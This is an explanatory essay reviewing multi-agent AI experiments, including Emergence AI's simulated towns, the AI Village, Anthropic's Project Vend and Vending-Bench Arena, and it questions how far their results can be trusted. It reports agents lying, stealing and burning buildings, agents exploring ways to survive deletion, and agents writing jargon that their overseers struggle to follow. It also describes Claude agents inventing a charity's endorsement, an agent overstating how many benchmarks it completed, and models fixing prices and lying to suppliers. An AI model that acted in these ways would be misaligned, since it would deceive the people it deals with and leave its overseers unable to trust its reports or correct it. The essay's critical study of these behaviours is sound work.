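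The classifier flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but checking them against the ledger confirmed only 12. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of a theft or a fire. The audit also found that Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns only two vote trades went through, and no bribe did.

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, even though the prompt told the agents not to vote for everything. They passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. Agents that vote for nearly everything aren't deliberating much, although Akkil and colleagues call the town a stable deliberative democracy.

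### A town with an arson tool

The agents could burn buildings because the designers had given them a tool for it. In the tool's description, the designers called arson an extreme criminal act and said that only a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos" should use the tool. The tools for punching and stealing came with similar warnings. Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create real moral dilemmas.

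The prompt encouraged crime as well as making it possible. Each agent had to maintain its "influence" as well as its energy, and the prompt listed ways to do so: getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, and asserting social dominance, including by punching and intimidating others. Agents were then told that physical violence was criminal. Some roles also encouraged crime. The "conflict mediator" had to manufacture conflict and could use physical confrontation. The intelligence specialist was told to take what it could and stay several moves ahead of the others.

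All five towns had the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why Claude's agents committed no crimes and Gemini's committed hundreds. That difference is evidence about the models, but the prompt affects how to interpret it. An agent that punches somebody here may be following the hint about influence, playing a character in what looks like a game, or disregarding the law. These explanations have different implications for an agent that manages a company's accounts, and the crime count can't distinguish between them. Running the town without the hint, or with milder roles, would help.

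To limit costs, Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions of the models, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking of companies. They describe the models as matched by cost, but Sonnet is not Anthropic's cheapest line, and they ran Grok in its non-reasoning mode. Part of the gap between the two towns may also come from comparing a mid-sized model with a small one running without reasoning.

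The researchers ran each town several times and say the general pattern held, but the numbers varied. They published figures for only one representative run of each town, so readers can't tell how much the numbers varied.

### Does company change an agent's behaviour?

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5 Mini agents. The paper compares how often each model's agents broke the rules there and among their own kind, as a percentage of all their actions:

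| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI has drawn most attention to the last row. In its online report, the company says that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but began to use intimidation and theft when placed with agents running on other models. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which the paper calls normative drift.

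The 0.04% comes from three acts by Kade, a Claude agent with the role of risk researcher. Its neighbour Flora, a Gemini agent, was burning down the town. Flora burned Kade's home, and burned the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. Kade broke no other rules in its 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke none.

Three acts are too few to show a change. In the Claude-only town, Kade took 1,826 actions. If it had broken rules there at exactly the same rate as in the mixed town, the expected number of violations would be:

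1,826 × 3 / 4,122 ≈ 1.3

If the average is 1.3, the chance of seeing none is still about one in four. The three acts were also part of a single quarrel, so they are even weaker evidence than three separate crimes would be.

There is also a simpler explanation than Kade learning bad behaviour from its neighbours. Kade may have had the same tendency to retaliate in both towns, but no reason to act on it in the Claude-only town, where nobody burned its house. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have the software burn down Kade's house in a town full of Claude agents. If Kade then steals from a suspected arsonist, it is reacting to the fire. If it steals only after living among thieves, its neighbours have changed what it considers acceptable.

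Either result would matter to someone deploying the agent, because a test with well-behaved partners wouldn't predict what it does after a provocation. But the two results would need different remedies. An operator can protect an agent from arson with access controls, while an agent that picks up its neighbours' norms might carry them into its next job.

Grok's rate changed much more and in the opposite direction, falling by about nine tenths. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the restraining influence of a mostly law-abiding population. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations the paper counted, so the other eight residents were indeed fairly peaceful.

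Roles may explain part of the drop. The figure for Grok's own town covers all ten roles, but the Grok agents in the mixed town had only the scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist roles. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were both fighting within 90 minutes in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed one. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both towns. The paper does compare one role across models. In single-model towns, Kade's role had a violation rate of 3.6% on Grok and zero on Claude, so the model clearly has a large effect.

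The number of crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the town may have developed some restraint of its own. But seven of its ten agents died, including one of the two main arsonists, Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Losing Mira could be enough to explain why crime levelled off.

That vote became the most widely reported event of the experiment. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that the company called it the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate. Mira described it in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence." The rules always let residents vote to remove anyone, including themselves, and a model trained on many novels can write a tragic ending without wanting to stop running.

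### Papers, monuments and a missing neighbour

Agents in these towns can write text that outlasts any one agent's context, and sometimes the agent itself. The mixed town produced 211 blog posts and 149 notices on a public board. On the 12th day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions and a probability for each so that others could score them later. The post cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade. Lovely also placed 47 bricks in a five-column monument to agents who had died.

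Akkil and colleagues describe this as a kind of self-organised research programme that short tests can't reveal. The continuity is impressive, although the prompt included a general request for it. The prompt presented scientific exploration as the richest calling in the town, and Lovely's role was to preserve shared history and create culture. The researchers didn't rely on the post's numbers, and they don't report whether the predictions came true.

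Shared writing can also preserve a mistake. The survivors of the mixed town voted to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall's records listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The others all trusted the record and, over several days, passed a welcome protocol, ordered the restoration of the town's founding history and published a letter telling Lux that its arrival changed everything.

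TerraLingua, another simulated world, gives written records a larger role. Its agents have limited lifespans and compete for scarce resources, and later agents can find and build on the texts they leave behind. Its researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour and families of texts that develop from earlier ones, which resembles how human culture accumulates. In the Emergence towns, no new agent ever arrived, so nobody had to learn the town's history from its documents alone.

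The Emergence towns also had some central control, exercised by four additional agents that were invisible to the residents. One administered proposals and carried out those that passed, one wrote a daily newspaper, and the other two reviewed blog posts and new tools. Like a game master in Concordia, they gave no resident a goal, but they decided which posts appeared and what counted as news.

### Rumours, phishing and private slang

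Emergence AI released a second experiment, Emergence World 2, on September 15, 2026. This time the researchers also deliberately disrupted the towns. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial in which they introduced phishing attacks and misinformation. According to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, one of the disruptions was a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world.

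Barkley counts seven towns. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, based on the full report, counts eight. Seven of these each used a single developer's models, and the eighth used a mix. The models were newer and mostly larger than those in the first experiment. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5.

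In the first experiment, the GPT-5 Mini town died out within a week. The town run on the newer GPT-5.5 lasted more than two weeks, so the early deaths probably had more to do with GPT-5 Mini being a small model than with OpenAI's models in general. Grok's town again failed on the fourth day, even with a newer model. This time its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

In one scenario, agents accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. A good long-running simulation can track whether a false claim spreads from the first agent that believes it and whether anybody corrects it. But the agents in the first experiment turned to theft, lies and a vote for removal without any planned shock, so a vote to remove somebody after a rumour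 isn't necessarily a result of the rumour. Testing whether the rumour caused the vote requires a matching town without the rumour, and preferably several towns of each kind.

Newspapers were most interested in how the agents talked. In the Claude town, "cold hands" came to mean independent reviewers. Agents in the Mistral town used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times, as a reminder that others would hold their past actions against them. The GPT-5.5 agents' messages became shorter and ungrammatical, while the Gemini agents' messages became wordier and full of jargon.

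By the study's measure, 40% of messages in the Gemini town were opaque, 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. La Nación reports higher figures, up to about 55% for Gemini, which seem to be peaks rather than averages, and puts Qwen and Mistral below 5% nearly all the time. It describes these as messages the researchers couldn't understand, but according to The Insider, other language models scored the messages by judging whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The figures don't show how many messages a person who had read the town's records from the start would have failed to understand.

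Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than his team expected. The study is more cautious and notes that shared jargon alone doesn't show an intention to hide anything, which seems right. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, and that he and his colleagues have studied the same process for twenty years in simple models, groups of people and language models. One member introduces a term, others copy it, and soon nobody explains it any more. People on hospital wards and trading floors do this too. Evidence of concealment would have to show the agents using more slang when they discussed something forbidden, or when they learned that people were reading.

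Nitta's broader point is that having access to a conversation doesn't guarantee understanding it. This is a problem for human overseers even if the agents have nothing to hide.

### Would a shorter test have found the same?

Emergence AI argues that ordinary tests, which involve one task and produce a score within hours, miss drift, the small changes in behaviour that build up as agents accumulate memories and react to each other. An agent that runs a company's customer service will work for months, and a test that lasts an afternoon won't reveal a change in its behaviour in the third week.

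The strongest support for this comes from the Claude town, which had the cleanest record. The classifier flagged nothing there during the first nine days. The first two flags came on the tenth day, and by the end there were 29, including the 18 confirmed lies about credits. Claude would have scored perfectly on both honesty and order in a one-week test. Kade's thefts also came on the tenth day.

The biggest differences between the towns appeared much sooner. Grok's agents were punching each other within hours. Akkil and colleagues write that the towns had diverged within the first week and that their final states were more or less settled by then. Someone who only wanted to know which of these models would start a fight could have stopped after a day or two and run each town many more times instead.

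Researchers can pursue both aims together. The software stores the whole state of a town, so a researcher could save one on the ninth day and restart it 50 times, with a different neighbour, a milder prompt or no arson tool. These short continuations would show how often the lying starts and what it depends on, and they would cost little more than a few full runs.

Emergence concludes more broadly that training can't make such agents safe and that they need a separate layer of mathematically proven safeguards. Verdict reports Nitta's view that no amount of model-level guardrails will keep these systems predictable. Emergence sells agents and orchestration systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how those customers see the problem. The first experiment didn't test the claim, because the towns differed only in their models and none had stronger safeguards than the others.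 Training and some warnings in a prompt were enough to keep Claude's ten agents from any punches, thefts or fires for 15 days.

Part of the argument is sound without any experiment. A warning in a tool's description works only if the model follows it, whereas a check in the software blocks the action even if the model attempts it. The towns already used such checks to keep agents from doing research outside the library. The designers could have added one for arson, which would have stopped Flora from burning anything. Software checks would have done less to prevent the lies, because the agents told them in ordinary messages.

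## What do agents working in open settings show?

Emergence AI's designers decided what their agents could burn, steal or vote on. Agents on the open internet have no such list of actions, and they have to deal with websites that change without notice and strangers who may not answer an email. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a test that gives agents a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. Researchers run such a test only a few times and learn mainly from reading the agent's logs. They may help when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill they are testing.

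In one test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable piece of help, when it couldn't find a login it had been given. It also made up a phone number for Apple's form. A benchmark that recorded only whether the app was published would not have shown that the number was made up.

### How the AI Village works

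The AI Village puts a whole group of agents in an open setting. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI can do, started it in April 2025. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes the routine:

1. The organisers post a goal in a group chat, usually on a Monday. Most goals are shared, such as organising an event, but some are competitions.
2. Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access and an email account. Its prompt contains some basic instructions, its own memory, recent chat messages and its latest actions.
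3. The agent takes one action at a time, such as clicking, typing or sending a message, and gets a screenshot back after each.
4. After 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to write down what it wants to remember. It adds this note to the agent's memory and clears the rest of the context.
5. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it in a shorter form.

The village is near the independent end of the range because no controller divides the work, although the agents usually don't choose their goal. The organisers typically send one to four steering messages a week, and agents now need the organisers' approval before contacting people who haven't written to them first.

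The village began with four agents running for two hours a day. By 2026 it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay in *Asterisk* by Kozobarich, an outside observer. The total rose from 8 to 216 agent-hours a day.

The agents raised $1,984 for charity in their first 38 days, according to AI Digest. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that they also held an event in a San Francisco park that drew 23 people, sold $200 of merchandise and ran a newsletter with 98 subscribers. They tried to run a psychology experiment too, but they recruited only 39 of the 126 participants they needed and forgot to include the conditions they wanted to compare.

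Tekofsky also reports that a single agent given a village goal was typically about as effective as the whole village. She gives no figures, but this fits the controlled tests, in which teams had little advantage over one agent on a shared task. The chat did help in a contest to complete as many online games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the organisers reran the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

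### A rejection that became an endorsement

In October 2025, the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and the Claude agents emailed aid organisations to promote it. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, traces what happened to one reply:

1. Heifer International, a development charity, sent separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
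2. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".
3. Opus 4.1 recorded this claim in its memory, next to its own note of the rejection.
4. In later emails, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded. In fact, another agent, OpenAI's o3, had run that test.
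5. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

Part of the mistake reached the organisers' website. A summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) says that Heifer had at least reviewed the tool.

Kozobarich warns that repeated summaries preserve an agent's conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. That may have helped the claim persist, because the agents stored it as something to mention in every email. But it doesn't explain how the claim arose. Sonnet 4.5 misread the rejection itself, not a summary of it, and Opus 4.1 still had the rejection in its memory while it was writing the false emails.

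A single Claude agent would probably have exaggerated too. For their next goal, the agents promoted a word game with no false claim to start from, but their emails still became untrue, usually after five to ten messages. Haiku 4.5 said that healthcare organisations were using the game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers. The agent that invented a phone number for Apple was working alone. Working in a group led the agents to share the same falsehood. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, and without Sonnet 4.5's message it might have invented something else.

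The choice of model may also matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were all truthful, but it sent only seven, and the Claude agents often sent about that many word-game emails before making false claims.

Settling the question would take a new experiment. A researcher could give copies of one model the same rejection and the same outreach task, varying whether the agent works alone or with teammates, and whether it always sees the original email or only its own notes on it. If lone agents with the email in view claimed an endorsement as often as the others did, neither the group nor the memory system would explain the claim. If the claim was common only in groups, the messages between agents would be the likely cause.

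### A scavenger hunt that nobody could enter

In August 2025, the agents had a few days off between goals. The organisers told them they would soon be able to ask people to do things in the physical world, and invited ideas. In Kozobarich's account, Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised each other's ideas and kept adding to them. Within five minutes the hunt had become the "Global Data Mosaic", with buried time capsules, environmental sensors, QR codes and events in 24 time zones. o3 drew a flowchart and planned an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense given the previous one, but together they obscured the original idea.

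The day-by-day record in AI Digest's *Holiday* suggests problems besides size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote this summary, which differs from Kozobarich's account on some points, including who thought of the hunt. According to the summary, o3 made an online form for participants that only o3 could open. The agents struggled with the link until a person posted the correct one on the third day, and then all but one found they couldn't type in the form. A much simpler photo challenge would have failed with the same form. Meanwhile, Gemini asked for a photo of someone's surroundings and promptly received one of a garden.

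It is hard to say whether one agent would have made the same mess. Mutual praise needs at least two agents, but the village's agents also did plenty of pointless work individually. When they had to test themselves on benchmarks, Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 but had done only a fraction of them. Kozobarich compares the hunt to an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which the agents' constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. Hall's agents also worked as a group, so his result doesn't show what one agent would have done either.

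The group was useful in one respect. o3 had tested its link and thought it worked, but the other agents discovered that it didn't. Working alone, o3 might have published the link and waited for data that could never arrive.

To test how the group affects the plan, a researcher could let one agent brainstorm for as many turns as all four had together, then count the parts in each plan. A third version could include an agent whose only job is to remove things. The researcher should also check whether anybody manages to take part, since a plan's length doesn't determine whether it works.

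Two other episodes depended more clearly on the group. While organising the park event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents believed it was real. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how agents would write such "facts" into their own memories. The four agents each spent more than eight hours searching for the list, or over 32 agent-hours in total, whereas o3 working alone would have wasted only its own time.

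In a later game with secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 produced the message with its timestamp, but the other agents still began to doubt the record, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. Kozobarich sees a parallel in *TerraLingua* (2026), where written records helped only when later agents used them.

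### One history, run once

These stories are good evidence that such failures can happen, and the logs show how they unfold. But they can't establish how often the failures happen, because there is only one village, normally with one copy of each model and one memory per copy. For example, during the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its own misclicks as software bugs and then expected more bugs. Tekofsky points out that a fresh copy of Gemini might never have developed this habit. The logs alone also can't establish why something happened, since the models, their memories, the goal and the websites were all changing at the same time.

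Researchers can count events within a single history, but they need to interpret the counts carefully. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. However, the agents may have had no reason to lie in most of the 109,000 cases. The search also looked only for stated intentions, so it wouldn't count the Heifer emails, because Tekofsky found no stated intention behind them.

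Repeating a goal doesn't solve the problem if the world has changed in the meantime. The village held a second charity fundraiser in 2026, with much more capable models, and raised $510, about a quarter of the first total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to changes in the human audience. Most of the original donors had been viewers, but by 2026 fewer people were watching, they could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also did most of their promotion on websites for other AI agents. The amount raised therefore reflects the audience at least as much as the agents' ability.

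AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* gives researchers nearly complete logs on request. Researchers can use them to check whether the best-known stories are typical of the village, but not whether a second village would have produced the same stories.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

A shop has accounts, so its results are easier to measure. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius was a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

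For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company put a manager above the shopkeeper. This agent, called Seymour Cash, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back and ask for approval of financial decisions. Unlike the CEO in Anthropic's game-building swarms, Cash could turn requests down. Anthropic reports these changes:

| What the shop gave customers | After the manager arrived |
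|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Free items | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credit | Doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment | More than 100 refused, but about eight times as many approved |

The manager approved nearly nine out of ten requests. Much of the generosity moved from discounts to refunds and credit, and a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it. Anthropic suggests the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

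The manager also didn't make up for the shopkeeper's poor judgement, probably because both agents ran on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions months in advance, both agents responded enthusiastically. Another employee had to tell them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Claudius also remained easy to fool. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded it that a colleague called Mihir had won, and it announced that Mihir was the new CEO.

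Other changes seem to have helped more. Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, a rule that doesn't require a manager. It also added a separate agent to design and sell custom merchandise. This agent did better than Cash, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work.

The shop's improvement doesn't show how much any one of these changes helped. Between the phases, Anthropic also switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions and gave Claudius tools to see what it had paid for each item and to collect payment before ordering. Staff grew tired of haggling, too. The shop eventually had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, so Anthropic could have tested the manager fairly in a real shop by switching it on and off in alternate weeks at each site and keeping everything else the same.

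### The same business, alone and with rivals

Andon Labs also makes a simulated version of the business, which researchers can run repeatedly. In Vending-Bench 2, one model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

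TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported results for both versions in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 led the table for models working alone, with an average of $11,182. In an Arena round on July 24, it came second:

| Model | Final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 |

Opus 5, the model that did best alone, didn't win against rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents the $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, which would put it first there too. TechFeed's account is more likely right, because it identifies the figure as the average of five runs in the single-agent test.

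An earlier pair of models shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 led the single-agent test, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, but GPT-5.5 beat it in the Arena. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for that result, in which he has an interest. Two cases of the lead changing between tests are only weak evidence of a general rule, especially as $400 separated the leaders in July and another round could easily reverse their order.

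There is still good reason to expect the rankings to differ, because a model's balance in the Arena depends on what its rivals charge. In the July simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. A model that keeps to such an agreement can lose customers even if it runs its machine as well as before. Opus 5's lower balance in the Arena doesn't mean it became worse at business, since three machines were competing for the same customers.

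The Arena also shows conduct that isn't possible for a model working alone. Its agents agreed on prices by email, much as Anthropic's simulated sellers did over a private channel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In another case, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also lied to suppliers, which a model can do without a rival.

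Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the Claude models' lies, cartels and refused refunds in the Arena to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. He writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception, but the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. It also earned less than they did in both versions of the test. Removing the training seems to have reduced the misconduct without ending it, and may also have made the model worse at business.

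Andon Labs is now trying to combine real settings with repeatable tests. According to ZenML, it copies the state of a real business into a simulation it calls a "digital clone". The company also had AI models manage a café in Stockholm, where a Gemini model lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it. With a clone of the café from the day of the change, the company could run both models repeatedly from the same starting position. This would show whether Gemini had managed badly or been unlucky, provided the simulated customers behaved like the real ones.

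### Who wrote the posts?

People can also interact with agents in an open setting, so what looks like an agent's idea may have come from a person. Until August 2025, anybody watching the AI Village could write in its chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes tricked them. The organisers then closed the chat to see what the agents would do by themselves.

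Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, had a much bigger problem of this kind. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Posts in which agents discussed their consciousness or founded a religion drew attention around the world. The security company Wiz then found an exposed database listing 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI.

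Ning Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), tried to work out from the timing of posts which agents had human help. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes its agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person who steps in with an instruction breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

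If an agent posts every four hours, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours, but the CV is about 1.3. Li traced six viral episodes and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

This is a good reason to distrust the viral stories, but the timing of posts is only indirect evidence of human involvement. An agent may post irregularly because it is replying to a busy discussion, and an agent that posts on a regular schedule may be playing a character its owner wrote. Measuring how much of Moltbook was human work would require the owners' instructions, which are mostly on private computers. In the AI Village, by contrast, researchers can read the organisers' messages alongside what the agents did next.

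Even without human help, a busy website may have few independent voices. During the 2026 fundraiser, a Claude Opus agent from the village joined ClawPrint, an agent blogging site with 37 writers. Tekofsky found that the agent had written 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments.

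## How much of a group's result belongs to the agents?

Some of what looked like the agents' own ideas on Moltbook probably came from their owners. The rules of a simulated world can also produce a good result that observers wrongly credit to the agents. Economists have a well-known example from 1993.

### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a laboratory market with programs that made random bids. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the idea came from a university course on computerised trading. His students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one by him, so he and Gode wrote a program one line long.

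The market had 12 traders, split into buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a private value for the goods, and each seller had a private cost. They traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader:

- **People:** graduate business students, using whatever strategy they liked.
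- **Constrained random traders:** programs that picked a random price but never one that would lose them money. A buyer stayed at or below its value, and a seller stayed at or above its cost.
- **Unconstrained random traders:** programs that picked any price from 1 to 200, even at a loss.

Neither kind of program had memory, learned anything or looked at the market. The researchers measured efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that the people and the constrained random traders both reached about 99%, while the unconstrained ones reached about 90% at best. Sunder writes that he and Gode were convinced they had made a programming error. They spent months looking for it and found many bugs, but none changed the result.

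The rice market helps explain this. Suppose its buyers bid at random between zero and their budgets. The buyer with $12 then bids more than the buyer with $4 five times out of six, and the auction gives priority to the higher bid. Sellers with low minimums have the same advantage over other sellers. The traders who ought to trade therefore usually do, although none of them is aiming for that result. Repeated bidding also gives a buyer and seller who miss their first chance to trade many more chances. Sunder reports that in a simple model, the efficiency of random traders can be as low as 50% if the auction ends after one round, but no lower than 81% if it continues.

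Without the ban on losses, the rice traders could continue until all ten had traded. Their total gain would then be $5, the same as in the unlucky independent run, no matter who traded with whom, because the budgets add up to $40 and the minimums to $35.

### What the critics found

People kept prices much more stable than constrained random traders did, which is a different measure of a market from efficiency. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat report that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. Programs with a simple way of learning from earlier bids achieved 1.74, so settling on a price takes some learning, but not much.

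Gjerstad and Shachat also object to treating the ban on losses as a market rule. A buyer who values a sack of rice at $12 but has $20 could bid $15, and no real market would stop her, since nobody else knows what the rice is worth to her. On this view, the ban is a small amount of rationality built into the trader, so the gap between the two kinds of random program is due to the traders. Sunder calls the ban such a weak form of rationality that it is hard to distinguish from the limits markets impose. The two sides disagree more about how to classify the ban than about its effect on efficiency.

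Other work shows that the result depends on the type of market. Cliff and Bruten (1997), whose criticism Ladley reviews, found that random traders behave less like people when supply and demand have very different shapes. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the 1993 figures and found that they depended crucially on a small, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading procedure. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* found that random traders were significantly less efficient than people in a series of connected markets. So the rules can account for nearly all of the result in one simple auction, but the traders' skill matters more in harder markets.

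### Swapping out the agents

A researcher can apply the same test to almost any simulation by keeping the world as it is, putting in agents that can't have the ability in question, and seeing how much of the result remains. The replacements' score is the baseline. One way to express what the original agents added, as in Wen and colleagues' measure, is to divide their improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible.

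In one of Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gain. The agents closed 89% of the gap between random bidding and the maximum if random bidders would get 50% in the same auction, but only 46% if random bidders would get 90%.

The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. Random agents can show whether a score requires any skill. Scripted agents that follow an obvious rule, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent, can show whether language models do anything cleverer. To test an orchestrator, a researcher can replace it with a fixed program that hands out the same subtasks in a set order.

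Experiments with random agents can also overturn an explanation that seems natural. In economists' market experiments, price limits affected the results even though they still allowed trade at the normal market price. Researchers supposed that people were changing their strategies in response to the limits. Gode and Sunder later ran the experiments with random traders, which have no strategies to change, and Ladley reports that five of the seven known effects still appeared.

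If a group gets the same result after random agents replace the original ones, the original agents may still have been skilled. The students in 1993 knew how to trade, as their steady prices showed, but the market would have been efficient without that skill. To find out what agents can do, a researcher needs a measure on which random agents fail.

### Does convincing talk show that a simulation works?

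Unlike random traders, language models can explain their bids. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that a sensible explanation doesn't show that the simulated market works like a real one, though it may persuade a reader that it does. They discuss simulations in which agents stand in for people. Researchers mostly check that such agents stay in character and sound coherent, but an agent can speak just like a rice trader and still make decisions that no rice trader would. If the simulation is to serve as evidence about society, the agents' decisions must also respond to incentives and constraints as people's do.

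Li and Tao add that the cause of a group's behaviour often lies outside the conversation, such as in the order in which agents act, what they can see or what they know at the start. Suppose a researcher wants to know how quickly a market reacts to a new tax on rice and announces the tax in all ten traders' prompts. Prices change at once. In a real market, some traders would hear about the tax late, so the researcher has built the fast reaction into the simulation, even though everything the traders say may be plausible.

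Li and Tao recommend changing one part of the simulated world at a time and checking whether the outcome changes as the proposed explanation predicts. In the tax example, telling only three traders should slow the reaction. They also recommend changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a prompt, and checking that the conclusion stays the same. They complain that many studies instead present a few selected conversations and report little about how much the results vary between runs. Their paper is an argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how many published simulations would fail these checks.

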